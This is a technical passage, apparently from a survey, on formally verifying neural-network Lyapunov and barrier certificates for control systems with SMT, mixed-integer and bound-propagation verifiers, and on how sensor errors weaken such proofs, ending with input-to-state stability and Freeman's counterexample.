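An SMT solver checks the negated claim, that some x satisfies 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 0.9 and D(x) ≥ 0. The solver dReal, which Chang and colleagues used in their training loop, computes a range for each expression over a box of states. It discards boxes where the constraint cannot hold and splits the rest into smaller boxes.

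dReal can return two answers. "Unsat" means that no state satisfies the query, which proves the inequality. "δ-sat" means that some state satisfies a slightly loosened query, here D(x) ≥ −δ, where δ is a tolerance that the user sets. Liu, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verified Physics-Informed Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, call such a solver δ-complete. An unsat answer is a proof, but a δ-sat answer is not a refutation. With δ = 0.001, dReal must answer unsat in the example, because D never rises above −0.02. With δ = 0.05 it may return x = 0.1 as a counterexample, although D is negative there.

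dReal accepts sines and exponentials, so it can handle most plants. Another SMT solver, Z3, decides polynomial inequalities exactly but has no sine function. Liu and colleagues worked around this by replacing the sine with polynomial bounds. Z3 then needed 10 milliseconds to prove that a quadratic function is a control Lyapunov function for the pendulum at every state. For a chain of six masses, which has 12 states, it needed less than a second. These queries were easy because they contained no neural network and put no limit on the command.

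Neural networks make the queries much harder. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) compares the same training loop using dReal and using a mixed-integer solver. On the pendulum, the two were about equally fast, at 6.0 and 8.1 seconds for the whole loop. On a cart balancing a pole, which has four states, every dReal run reached the two-hour limit without a result, while the mixed-integer runs finished in 0.9 hours on average.

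### Mixed-integer programming

A network of max(0, z) units is linear in pieces, and a variable that can only be 0 or 1 can record which piece applies. In the example, 2x − 1 lies between −0.8 and 0.8, and these constraints describe the hidden unit exactly:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ 2x − 1,  h ≤ 0.8a,  h ≤ 2x − 1 + 0.8(1 − a),  a = 0 or 1.

If a = 0, the constraints force h = 0 and x ≤ 0.5. If a = 1, they force h = 2x − 1 and x ≥ 0.5. The absolute value in D needs one more binary variable. The solver then maximises D subject to all these constraints and finds the exact maximum, −0.02.

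Once every binary variable has a value, the remaining problem is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But each additional unit doubles the number of combinations of values. In Yang and colleagues' pendulum example, the certificate has 40 hidden units and the controller has 32. V appears in the query twice, at x and at x⁺, so this encoding would need 112 binary variables for the hidden units alone. Solvers rule out most combinations without trying them, but the worst-case time still grows exponentially.

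This method also requires the plant to be linear, so Wu and colleagues divide the region into boxes and enclose the plant between linear lower and upper bounds in each box. The enclosure allows every next state the real plant can reach, and some it can't, so the proof is sound if the solver finds no violation. If the solver finds a violation that the real plant cannot produce, the program splits the box and tries again.

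The limits on each unit's input, ±0.8 in the example, must contain every value the input can take. Otherwise, the constraints exclude real states and the solver may "prove" a false claim. Wu and colleagues compute safe limits by passing intervals through the network layer by layer.

### Bound propagation, with one split by hand

The verifier α,β-CROWN computes an upper bound on D that holds over a whole box. If the bound is negative, the inequality holds at every state in the box.

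Interval arithmetic gives the crudest bound. Over the interval from 0.1 to 0.9, −0.8x lies between −0.72 and −0.08, and h lies between 0 and 0.8. So |x⁺| is at most 0.72, and D is at most 0.72 − 0.1 = 0.62. This bound is far too high because it combines the largest possible |x⁺| with the smallest x, and no single state has both.

α,β-CROWN avoids much of this error by keeping each bound as a linear function of x. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the rules. If z ranges from a negative number ℓ to a positive number m, then max(0, z) lies below the straight line that joins its values at ℓ and m. It lies above the line αz for any α between 0 and 1. With α = 0, the calculation for the whole interval is:

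1. Since 2x − 1 ranges from −0.8 to 0.8, 0 ≤ h ≤ x − 0.1.
2. Therefore −0.8x ≤ x⁺ ≤ 0.2x − 0.1, which puts x⁺ between −0.72 and 0.08.
3. On that range, |x⁺| lies below the line joining its end values, so |x⁺| ≤ 0.144 − 0.8x⁺.
4. Since x⁺ ≥ −0.8x, |x⁺| ≤ 0.144 + 0.64x, and so D ≤ 0.144 − 0.36x.

At x = 0.1 this bound is 0.108, which is much lower than 0.62 but still positive, so it proves nothing. The program can tune the slope α, but in this example no slope makes the bound negative, so the program splits the interval at its midpoint, 0.5.

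On the left half, 2x − 1 is never positive, so h = 0, x⁺ = −0.8x and D = −0.2x, which is at most −0.02. On the right half, h = 2x − 1 and x⁺ = 1.2x − 1, which lies between −0.4 and 0.08. The line for the absolute value now gives |x⁺| ≤ 0.8 − 0.8x, so D ≤ 0.8 − 1.8x, which is at most −0.1. Both bounds are negative, so the proof covers all the infinitely many states between 0.1 and 0.9.

This method is called *branch-and-bound verification*. When a box has several dimensions, the program must also choose which side to cut. One rule is to cut the side along which the linear bound changes most. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once, which is the method's main speed advantage over SMT and mixed-integer solvers.

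For the full Lyapunov query, the program first runs a quick gradient search for counterexamples, then bounds the whole box once, and starts splitting only if both are inconclusive. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", where "unknown" means only that time ran out. To find the largest certified region, Yang and colleagues repeat the check with different values of ρ, halving the range of candidates each time.

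Continuous-time conditions contain ∇V or ∇h. The tutorial by Li and colleagues treats computing the gradient as further steps of the calculation and bounds them in the same way. For a barrier function, each box must satisfy h < 0 or ḣ ≥ −γh. If the barrier condition only requires that some permitted command satisfy it, the program checks only the corners of the command set, because the condition is linear in the command u and its best value always occurs at a corner.

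### Trouble near the target

The decrease in V shrinks to zero as the state approaches the target, so even a small error in a bound can hide the decrease near the target.

In the example, x⁺ = −0.8x near the target. Over a box from −w to w, a linear lower bound on V(x) = |x| can't be above zero at x = 0, while |x⁺| can be as large as 0.8w. The resulting upper bound on D is positive however small w is. Cutting the box exactly at zero solves the problem, because |x| and |x⁺| are then linear on each half and the bound can match D = −0.2|x|. Yang and colleagues changed the splitting rule of α,β-CROWN to favour cuts at the target.

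With V(x) = x², such a cut isn't enough. V changes by 0.64x² − x² = −0.36x². If the program bounds the two squares separately over a box from 0 to w, the best straight lines give an upper bound on this change of about 0.10w². Shrinking the box doesn't help, because the decrease shrinks as fast as the error.

SMT solvers have the same difficulty. Liu and colleagues call dReal's false counterexamples near the origin "inevitable". The usual remedies change what is proved near the target, and some prove a weaker property than convergence to it.

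An introductory example in the tutorial by Li and colleagues uses a decrease condition with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)V(x) < 10⁻⁶, where κ = 0.1. Applying this inequality repeatedly shows that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁶/κ = 10⁻⁵, but not that it reaches zero. If V(x) = |x|², the system ends up within about 0.003 of the target.

Chang and colleagues check only states outside a ball of radius r around the target. Wu and colleagues showed that, in discrete time, if V falls by at least ζ at every step outside the ball, a system starting at x₀ enters the ball after at most about V(x₀)/ζ steps. It may leave again, but the Lipschitz constants of the plant, the controller and V limit how far it goes, and it keeps returning. With a small enough ball, the system ends up as close to the target as one likes.

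A steeper controller requires a smaller ball. Wu and colleagues used r = 0.1 for the cart and pole, in a box extending to 1 in each coordinate. Their training started from an LQR controller whose command can change by about 48 units per unit of change in the largest coordinate. For that controller, the theorem's bound on the next state from the edge of the ball is at least 5, far outside the box, so the theorem would cover the controller only with a much smaller ball.

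In continuous time, the tutorial by Li and colleagues checks the decrease only where V lies between a small level c₁ and the outer level c₂. It also checks that the motion points inwards wherever the region V ≤ c₂ touches the side of the box. Every trajectory in the part of that region inside the box then enters the sublevel set V ≤ c₁ and stays there.

Liu and colleagues use a second certificate near the target. They first prove that a quadratic function is a valid certificate there under a linear controller. They then check the neural certificate only outside a small sublevel set, and prove that this set lies inside the region the quadratic function covers. A controller that switches between the two certificates therefore makes the system converge all the way to the target.

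### What a grid of samples can prove

Checking D at a finite set of states is far simpler than running a verifier. It amounts to a proof only if something limits how much D can change between the samples. Suppose that D has Lipschitz constant L and that every state of the region lies within a distance τ of some sample xᵢ. Then

D(x) ≤ D(xᵢ) + Lτ.

If D ≤ −m at every sample and the margin m is greater than Lτ, then D is negative everywhere.

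In the example, D is steepest between 0.5 and about 0.83, where its slope is −2.2, so L = 2.2. The margin is 0.02, so τ must be less than 0.02/2.2 ≈ 0.009. This requires 45 evenly spaced samples, whereas branch-and-bound proved the same inequality with one split. D is also negative at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, but with only these five samples, τ = 0.1 and Lτ = 0.22, which is eleven times the margin, so they don't prove that D is negative at the states in between.

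The Lipschitz constant L must also be a proven bound. In the example, adding the constants for the plant (1.2), the controller (2) and V(x) (1) gives L = 4.2, which nearly doubles the number of samples, to about 85.

The number of samples needed grows much faster with dimension. Suppose the margin and L stay the same as states are added, distance is measured by the largest coordinate, and the region is 0.8 wide in every direction. The grid then needs 45 samples along each axis, which makes 2,025 in two dimensions, 4.1 million in four, 8.3 billion in six and about 7 × 10¹⁹ in twelve. Near the target the margin shrinks to zero, so no finite grid can cover the target itself.

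Branch-and-bound also divides the region, but it makes small boxes only where it needs them. In each box, a bound based on a Lipschitz constant has an error proportional to the box's width. If the program instead uses the slope at one point and a limit on how fast the slope changes, the error is proportional to the square of the width, so halving the width divides the error by four. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses bounds of this kind. Each box takes slightly longer to check, but the search needs far fewer boxes.

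### Random samples and guarantees with a stated probability

Random sampling gives a weaker guarantee than verification, but the number of samples it needs does not depend on the system's dimension. The method checks an already fixed certificate at N states drawn independently from a chosen distribution. If more than a fraction p of the distribution violated the condition, the chance that all N samples pass would be less than (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.001, 13,809 samples bring this chance below one in a million. This is the simplest form of a *scenario bound*.

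The samples must be new, because networks trained on the same states may have adapted to them, and passing the test would no longer be strong evidence. Scenario theory covers some cases where the samples also determine the certificate. For a convex problem with k adjustable parameters, (2/p)(ln(1/q) + k) samples are enough, where q is the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion. With ten parameters and the same p and q, that is about 48,000 samples. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the formula doesn't apply directly.

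Even a correct scenario bound does not prove stability, because it limits how much of the region violates the condition but not where the violations are. In a disc of radius 1, a ring with radius 0.5 and width 0.001 covers only 0.1 per cent of the area, but any continuous path from outside the ring to the centre must cross it. If V fails to decrease on the ring, trajectories could stop there. A test with 13,809 random states would very probably find this ring but could miss a much thinner one. The bound also depends on the distribution from which the test states are drawn. A controller steers the system towards certain states, so states that are rare in the test may be common in use.

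Plain testing offers even less. Without a Lipschitz bound or a sampling distribution, a million successful simulations prove only that those million simulations succeeded.

### Run times and dimensions

In the clearest comparison of verifiers, Yang and colleagues compared the times of α,β-CROWN and the mixed-integer verifier on the same networks, which they trained with the method of Wu and colleagues. On the cart and pole, α,β-CROWN took 129 seconds and the mixed-integer verifier took 448. On a planar vertical-take-off aircraft (PVTOL) with six states, they took 217 and 1,935 seconds. α,β-CROWN was slower on the pendulum, because starting the program took most of the time.

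Changing the training can make verification even easier. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains on boxes of states as well as single states. For each box, the loss includes the verifier's upper bound on the violation, so gradient descent produces networks that are easy to verify. Training splits boxes that remain unproven, and the final verification can start from these smaller boxes.

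| Plant | States | Wu's model, Wu's verifier | Wu's model, α,β-CROWN | Yang's model | Shi's model | Shi's model, reusing training boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 7.8 s | 11.3 s | 33 s | 12.4 s | 1.8 s |
| Path-following vehicle | 2 | 13.3 s | 11.7 s | 39 s | 19.2 s | 3.0 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 448 s | 129 s | – | 68 s | 2.7 s |
| PVTOL | 6 | 1,935 s | 217 s | – | 109 s | 16 s |
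| Planar quadrotor | 6 | – | – | 1.1 h | 144 s | 49 s |

The last three columns give times for different networks with different certified regions, so they compare whole methods. For the quadrotor, Shi and colleagues certified a region about 16 times as large as the one Yang and colleagues certified. The shortest times also exclude work done during training, which took 1.5 hours for the quadrotor.

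The verification problem grows quickly. The final verification visited about 18,000 boxes for the cart and pole, 41 million for the PVTOL and 154 million for the quadrotor. It visited 2.7 billion for a version of the quadrotor whose query has eight dimensions because it includes a state estimator's error. Shi and colleagues note that their method, like earlier ones, covers only low-dimensional systems.

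In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) call scalability "the central obstacle" in verifying nonlinear systems with neural controllers. They say solvers that search through combinations of cases cannot handle large networks, and methods that only propagate bounds lose too much precision. Their own method combines the two approaches. It encloses the plant between linear bounds and splits on the states of the controller's hidden units while refining the enclosure. It also tracks how quantities at different time steps depend on each other. The method improved on earlier solvers, but they still describe realistic network sizes and dynamics as beyond the state of the art they set out to improve.

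Controllers not trained for verification are even harder to verify. In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (2026) looked for forward invariant sets for 45 finished controllers, such as a regulator might receive from a manufacturer. They trained an invertible network to transform the state space so that a candidate set becomes a box, which α,β-CROWN can check. They found a proven set for all 45, but the sets for the five PVTOL controllers had at most 0.025 per cent of the target volume. The proofs also show only that the system stays in the set, not that it converges. The method of Yang and colleagues, which was designed to train the controller and certificate together, found no set for any of the 45 when the controller was kept fixed.

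### Errors in published verifications

A verifier can answer its query correctly without proving the intended claim if the query is wrong. This happened with the PVTOL result of Wu and colleagues, which they presented as the first automatically found, provably stable controller for that aircraft.

They meant to check every state in the box [−1, 1]⁶ except those in a small cube around the target, where the largest coordinate, ignoring signs, is below 0.1. Yang and colleagues found that the code used the smallest coordinate instead, so it skipped every state with any coordinate closer to zero than 0.1. The check therefore covered 0.9⁶ of the box, or about 53 per cent, instead of all but a millionth. The skipped states included all those in which the aircraft is level or nearly level, and no trajectory can reach the target without passing through skipped states.

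Wu and colleagues corrected the code in December 2023. With the correct region, Yang and colleagues could not get the training to finish on the PVTOL. The times of 217 and 1,935 seconds are for the faulty region, which Yang and colleagues kept so that both verifiers had the same task. The times are a fair comparison of the verifiers' speed, but neither is for a valid stability proof. Shi and colleagues later trained and verified a PVTOL controller with their own method.

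Yang and colleagues also cite reports of errors and reproducibility problems in Chang and colleagues' work on systems with more than two states, but do not describe them. As the previous section explained, Chang and colleagues' controllers may also fail to hold the plant still at the target. A solver that checks only whether V decreases outside a small ball can miss this, because its query does not cover the target.

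### What a passed check covers

A proof covers the equations in the verification query, with the specific numbers used in them. For the pendulum, Wu and colleagues used a mass of 0.15, a length of 0.5 and a time step of 0.05 seconds. Their result holds for that pendulum at the time steps. Extending it to a heavier weight or to motion between steps requires a further argument.

The query also specifies the controller's input. In the one-state example, that input is the true state, so the result is an exact-state certificate, however finely the program splits the boxes. To cover inputs that differ from the true state, the query would have to include the measurement error as a separate variable.

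## What does a wrong reading do to a valid certificate?

Suppose a verifier has proved that V decreases throughout a region when the controller reads the state x exactly. If the controller instead reads x̂ = x + e, the error e can affect V only through the command π(x + e).

### The extra term in the decrease condition

In continuous time, adding and subtracting the intended command gives

V̇ = ∇V·(f(x) + g(x)π(x)) + ∇V·g(x)(π(x + e) − π(x)).

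The first part is the rate that the verifier proved to be negative. The second part comes from the measurement error and has size at most |∇V·g(x)| L_π ε, where L_π is the controller's Lipschitz constant. V still falls wherever the proved rate of decrease exceeds this bound.

In discrete time, let L_u be the largest distance by which one unit of command can shift the next state, and L_V the Lipschitz constant of V. The wrong command shifts the next state by at most L_u L_π ε, so

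V(F(x, π(x + e))) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + L_V L_u L_π ε.

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, do the same for barrier functions, treating π(x̂) − π(x) as an actuator error. The same approach applies to other faults that shift the command. In *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (2022), the fault is the error a network makes when imitating a controller known to stabilise the plant. If this error is small enough, the system converges exponentially, but only to a neighbourhood of the target.

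A sensor error has the same effect in a plant with one state, ẋ = x + u, which drifts away from zero if nothing controls it. The controller u = −3x turns this into ẋ = −2x, and with V = ½x² the proved rate is V̇ = −2x². Now let the reading be off by at most ε = 0.1. The motion becomes ẋ = x − 3(x + e) = −2x − 3e, so

V̇ = −2x² − 3xe ≤ −2x² + 0.3|x|.

The right-hand side is negative when |x| > 0.15, so every trajectory approaches the interval |x| ≤ 0.15, which is the *residual set*. The interval cannot be smaller, because a sensor that always reads 0.1 too low gives ẋ = −2x + 0.3, and the state settles at 0.15.

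This calculation must use the controller's Lipschitz constant, which is 3, rather than the closed loop's, which is 2. In the closed loop, the plant's drift partly cancels the controller's pull, but a wrong reading changes only the pull. *Lyapunov Neural ODE State-Feedback Control Policies* (2024) has a bound of the same form that uses the closed loop's constant, but that bound is for a perturbation of the state itself. Applying it to a sensor error would give a residual set of |x| ≤ 0.1, which is too small.

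A steeper controller can leave a smaller residual set. With u = −kx, the residual set of this plant is |x| ≤ kε/(k − 1). For ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.3 with k = 1.5, 0.15 with k = 3 and 0.11 with k = 11. A larger k amplifies the sensor error, but it also makes V fall faster. The bound stays above the sensor error ε however large k is.

This changes if the controller acts only every 0.1 seconds, on the approximate plant x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1u. The residual set is still 0.11 for k = 11, but it grows to 2 for k = 20, because each command overshoots the target and leaves the state almost as far away on the other side. Nanayakkara and colleagues similarly warn that stronger corrections in their own barrier controllers help at first, but excessive ones make the command so sensitive to the reading that the controller tolerates less error.

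### A bounded region always tolerates some error

Take two levels c₁ < c₂ of V inside the certified region, and consider the states with c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂. This set is closed and bounded and leaves out the target. The proved rate of decrease is continuous and positive on it, so it has a smallest value m > 0. Let G be the largest value of |∇V·g| on the set. If

G L_π ε < m,

then V falls at every one of these states, whatever the error does. A trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ never rises above c₂, and it reaches V ≤ c₁ after a time of at most (c₂ − c₁)/(m − G L_π ε).

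A continuous controller tolerates some positive ε even if it has no Lipschitz constant. On a closed and bounded set, a small enough error in the reading changes the controller's command by less than m/G. Sontag's *Stability and stabilization* (1999) gives this argument and points out that it fails for a controller that jumps between commands. Near a jump, a tiny error can produce a completely different command. The argument also requires a bounded region. Over the whole state space, m can be zero or G infinite, and some systems that are stable from every starting state under exact readings then tolerate no fixed error.

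To show only that trajectories stay in V ≤ c₂, it is enough to check the states where V = c₂. *Output Feedback Controllers Based on a Bank of High-Gain Observers* (2019) derives its limit on sensor noise in this way, from the smallest rate of decrease on the boundary of a sublevel set.

The formula with m and G can be much too strict because it combines the slowest decrease with the largest effect of the error, even when they occur at different states. In the one-state example, take the states with 0.3 ≤ |x| ≤ 1. The slowest decrease is m = 2 × 0.3² = 0.18, at |x| = 0.3, while G = 1 occurs at |x| = 1. With L_π = 3, the formula allows errors below 0.06. Comparing the two terms at each state separately gives 2|x| > 3ε, which allows errors below 0.2.

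### Why the proof fails near the target

The decrease in V vanishes near the target, which already makes verification difficult and also means that a sensor error of fixed size can outweigh the decrease there. For a typical smooth V, the decrease shrinks like |x|² and the extra term from the error only like ε|x|, so the extra term is larger within some distance proportional to ε. Within that distance, the decrease condition no longer determines whether V rises or falls. The certificate then supports only *practical stability*, meaning convergence to a neighbourhood of the target whose size depends on the error.

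The exception is an error that shrinks as the state approaches the target. If a badly calibrated sensor misreads x by at most a fraction c of its value, the one-state example gives V̇ ≤ −2x² + 3cx². This bound is negative for every x ≠ 0 if c < 2/3, so the state converges to zero.

The residual set can also be larger than the region where the decrease fails. A trajectory inside that region can move in any direction, so only a sublevel set of V that contains the whole region is certain to contain the trajectory afterwards. *Uniform semiglobal practical asymptotic stability for non-autonomous cascaded systems and applications* therefore starts from an inequality that holds outside one ball and proves convergence to a larger one. If V = x₁² + 100x₂² and the decrease may fail within a distance r of the target, the smallest sublevel set that contains this disc is V ≤ 100r². This set extends to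 x₁ = 10r, so the state may move ten times as far from the target as the edge of the disc.

### When the residual set does not fit

A residual set is only useful if it lies inside the certified region. Suppose a verifier has proved the discrete-time condition with κ = 0.1 for all states with V(x) < 0.8, and the constants are L_V = 10, L_u = 0.05 and L_π = 20. Their product is 10, so an error of ε = 0.01 can raise the next value of V by 0.1:

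V(x⁺) ≤ 0.9V(x) + 0.1.

This bound proves a decrease in V only where V(x) > 1, and no certified state has a V that large. It also doesn't prove that the system stays in the certified region, because from V = 0.79 it allows a next value of 0.811, which is outside the region.

Halving the error to 0.005 changes the result. The inequality becomes V(x⁺) ≤ 0.9V(x) + 0.05. From any state with V < 0.8, the next value is below 0.77, so the system stays in the region. V then falls towards 0.5, and after 20 steps it is at most about 0.54. In general, the region stays invariant if

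ε ≤ κρ/(L_V L_u L_π),

which is 0.008 here. An error slightly below this limit leaves a residual set that fills almost the whole region. Even with ε = 0.005, the residual set V ≤ 0.5 contains every state within 0.05 of the target, ten times the sensor error, because V rises by at most 10 per unit of distance.

If the certified region touches the edge of the box B in which the verifier checked the inequality, two more conditions must hold. The original proof shows that the intended next state lies in B, but the wrong command can shift the next state by up to L_u L_π ε = 0.005, so the intended next state must be at least that far inside the edge. The reading can also lie outside B when the true state is inside, so L_π must also be valid at such readings.

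### Why safety filters are fragile

A Lyapunov certificate guarantees the largest decrease, κρ, at the edge of its region, where a wrong command could push the system out. A safety filter has no such margin because it makes the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition, so whenever it intervenes, the condition holds with equality. On the boundary of the safe set, ḣ is then 0, and even a slight error in the wrong direction makes it negative.

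Take the plant ẋ = x + u again, with the safe set |x| ≤ 1, the barrier function h = 1 − x², α(h) = 2h and a nominal command of zero. For x > 0, the barrier condition is

x + u ≤ (1 − x²)/x,

which limits how fast the state may move outwards. Zero command satisfies it up to x ≈ 0.71. Beyond that, the filter applies u = 1/x − 2x. With exact readings, a state that starts between 0 and 1 drifts outwards, slows down and approaches 1 without crossing it.

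If the sensor reads 0.1 too low, then at x = 1 the filter uses 0.9 and sends the command 1/0.9 − 1.8 ≈ −0.69. The true motion is ẋ = 1 − 0.69 ≈ 0.31, so the state leaves the safe set. This happens because the barrier condition at 0.9 still permits an outward speed of 0.21, and the filter underestimates the plant's drift by 0.1. The state settles near 1.15, where the sensor reads 1.05.

A reading error of 0.1 shifts the resting point by about 0.15, almost the same as in the first example. The slope of 1/x − 2x at x = 1 is −3, so near the boundary the filter behaves like the controller u = −3x, except that its target is the boundary itself. A shift of this size around an ordinary target slightly reduces accuracy, but here it puts the state outside the safe set.

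Reducing the error shrinks the violation but doesn't remove it. If the sensor reads 0.001 too low, the state still settles near 1.0015. Changing α doesn't remove it either. At the original error, the more cautious-looking α(h) = 0.5h slows the approach to the boundary, but the state settles even further out, at 1.32, because the filter also pushes back less strongly once the state is outside. With α(h) = 10h it settles at 1.11, and no choice of α brings it below 1.1. The ordinary controller u = −3x, by contrast, keeps |x| ≤ 1 with any reading error up to 2/3, because at x = 1 it moves the state inwards at a speed of 2 when the reading is exact.

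The effect of an error on safety depends on its direction. A sensor that reads 0.1 too high makes the filter stop the state at about 0.85, which is safe but gives up part of the permitted range. *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses this asymmetry by requiring a bound only on how far the estimate can overstate safety, since understating it only makes the filter more conservative.

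A motor limit can turn the small violation into a complete failure. Suppose |u| ≤ 1. With exact readings the filter still works, because it never needs more than one unit of command inside the safe set. But once x exceeds 1, even the full command u = −1 leaves ẋ = x − 1 > 0, and x grows without bound. A sensor that always reads too low, however slightly, causes this from every starting state between 0 and 1.

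Nanayakkara and colleagues tested an ordinary barrier filter on a simulated robot in a corridor. The robot's nominal controller tracked a path that partly ran outside the corridor, so the filter had to intervene repeatedly. They shifted the readings so that the robot always appeared further inside the safe set than it was. The corridor extended 1 unit to each side, and the robot crossed the safety limit at an error level of 0.1, the smallest at which they report a violation. In a second simulation, of a Segway, the ordinary filter failed at an error level of 0.2. Designers can restore the guarantee by tightening the barrier condition to leave a margin for the error.

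### A failed proof and a failed system

The filter example shows the system failing, because it gives a specific error and a trajectory that leaves the safe set. The calculation with ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.8 shows only that the proof no longer applies, so the system may still converge.

Two plants with the same constants behave very differently. Both use u = −20x and V = 10|x|:

- The plant x⁺ = 1.9x + 0.05u becomes x⁺ = 0.9x with exact readings. If the sensor always reads 0.01 too low, x settles at 0.1. There V = 1, outside the certified region.
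- The plant x⁺ = 0.1x + 0.05u becomes x⁺ = −0.9x. With the same sensor, x settles at about 0.005 and V at about 0.05, deep inside the region.

In the second plant, the state changes sign at every step, so the effects of a constant offset largely cancel. Only an error that changes sign along with the state could drive V to 1. The bound is correct for both plants because it covers every error of size 0.01, but a particular sensor may never produce the worst one. If the error in the first example is a fast oscillation, e = 0.1 sin(20t), the state eventually stays within about 0.015 of zero, a tenth of the guaranteed limit.

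Tests with less carefully chosen errors give mixed results for the same reason. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) reports simulations of a twelve-state quadrotor that had to fly past an obstacle. Each run had a constant reading offset, drawn at random up to a limit set by a noise level ε. With an ordinary barrier filter, 0.1 per cent of 1,000 runs were unsafe at ε = 0.1 and 17.7 per cent at ε = 0.3. Without any filter, 100 and 81.9 per cent were unsafe at those noise levels. The filter prevented most collisions even though its proof, which assumes the exact state is known, did not cover runs with a wrong reading.

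They also drove a four-legged robot past two obstacles. Its position estimate was 15 centimetres too far to the right and understated the distance travelled by up to 18 per cent. The ordinary filter kept the robot safe in 7 of 10 trials. On some routes, the sideways error made the robot hit the first obstacle. On others, the robot hit the second obstacle because it was further along its path than estimated, although the sideways error alone would have steered it clear.

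Using Lipschitz constants makes the proof fail at smaller measurement errors than it has to, because a Lipschitz argument, as Dawson and colleagues note, assumes the worst possible variation everywhere. A loose estimate of the constant reduces the tolerated error further. For the small network with two hidden units, using the product of the layers' norms would halve the error that the proof tolerates.

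The bound also depends on the choice of V. Take the plant x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1u with u = −3x and ε = 0.1, whose true residual set is |x| ≤ 0.15. With V = |x|, the perturbed inequality is V(x⁺) ≤ 0.8V(x) + 0.03, which gives exactly 0.15. With V = x² on the region |x| ≤ 1, the Lipschitz constant of V is 2, and the inequality V(x⁺) ≤ 0.64V(x) + 0.06 proves only that |x| eventually falls to about 0.41. This bound is looser because the constant 2 is the slope of x² at the edge of the region, and the slope at 0.15 is only 0.3.

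A limit on the motor's output can remove the effect of a measurement error. Suppose the plant is ẋ = x + u, with u = −3x clipped to ±1. With exact readings, every state with |x| < 1 converges to zero. If the reading may be off by 0.1, the Lipschitz bound allows the command to be off by 0.3. At x = 0.9, the proved motion is ẋ = −0.1, so the bound can't rule out ẋ = 0.2, and the proof covers only |x| < 0.7. But the reading at x = 0.9 is at least 0.8, and every reading above 1/3 produces the full command of −1, so the error has no effect there. The system reaches |x| ≤ 0.15 from every state with |x| < 1. A verifier could prove this if it treated the reading error e as a variable instead of replacing the controller with its Lipschitz constant.

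Even when a reading error makes V rise at some states, the system may still converge. *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems* (2018) proves that trajectories reach a smaller set around the target if the states where V fails to decrease fast enough occupy a small enough volume. V may rise while a trajectory crosses these states, but the trajectory leaves them soon enough that V does not rise overall. The allowed volume depends on the dynamics. The theorem assumes a fixed closed loop, so it can cover an error that depends only on the state, such as a constant offset, but not one that changes freely over time.

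## Can every system that is stable under exact readings tolerate small sensor errors?

As the previous section showed, a continuous controller tolerates some error on any bounded region, but the amount it tolerates can shrink to zero as the region grows. For some plants, this happens with every continuous controller that acts only on the current reading. A controller that jumps between commands may tolerate no error, even on a bounded region.

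### Input-to-state stability

The standard way to require tolerance from every starting state is *input-to-state stability* (ISS), which Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989. A closed loop is input-to-state stable with respect to measurement error if every trajectory satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(ε),

where ε is the largest size that the error e reaches. The term β fades to zero as time passes. The function γ is zero at zero and increases continuously, and it limits the size of the residual set. The same β and γ must work for every starting state and every bounded error.

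The one-state example from the previous section, ẋ = x + u with u = −3x, has this property, because |x(t)| ≤ e^(−2t)|x(0)| + 1.5ε. A Lyapunov function can prove it. *Stability and stabilization* gives the theorem that a system is input-to-state stable exactly when some smooth V satisfies

V̇ ≤ −a(|x|) + b(|e|),

where a and b are zero at zero and increase without limit. In the example, V = ½x² satisfies V̇ ≤ −x² + 2.25e².

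A closed loop can be stable from every starting state under exact readings and still fail to tolerate small sensor errors. Take the plant ẋ = x³ + u and the controller u = −x³ − x, which cancels the cubic term and leaves ẋ = −x. If the sensor reads 0.1 too low, the cancellation is incomplete and ẋ = 0.3x² − 1.03x + 0.101. From any state above about 3.3, x then grows to infinity in finite time. The controller u = −2x³ − x avoids this because its cubic term is twice as large as cancellation requires. Under it, x moves towards zero whenever |x| is more than five times the size of the error.

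A better controller does not always exist. In *Asymptotic Controllability and Input-to-State Stabilization*, Malisoff and Sontag state the conjecture that if some continuous controller stabilises a control-affine plant from every starting state, then some continuous controller also makes it input-to-state stable with respect to sensor and actuator errors. This is a theorem for actuator errors alone, but Randy Freeman had already published a counterexample for sensor errors in 1995.

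### Freeman's counterexample

Freeman's plant has two states. Let Θ(a) be the matrix that rotates the plane by the angle a, and let A(x) be the diagonal matrix with entries −1 and |x|². The plant is

ẋ = (I + 2Θ(π/2)xxᵀ) Θ(|x|²) ( A(x)Θ(−|x|²)x + (0, u)ᵀ ).

A change of coordinates makes this much simpler. Let η = Θ(−|x|²)x, which rotates each state back by an angle equal to its squared distance from the origin. Then, as Sanfelice and Teel, in *On hybrid controllers that induce input-to-state stability with respect to measurement noise*, write it,

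η̇₁ = −η₁,  η̇₂ = |η|²η₂ + u.

With exact readings, the controller u = −|η|²η₂ − η₂ gives η̇₂ = −η₂, and every trajectory converges to the origin.

The sensor measures x, however, and a small error in x can be a large error in η. Trajectories that start on the line η₁ = 0 stay on it. In the original coordinates, this line is a double spiral, with positive η₂ on one arm and negative η₂ on the other. At distance r from the origin, the arms are about π/(2r) apart. At a distance of 16, a sensor error of 0.1 is enough to move the reading from one arm to the other.

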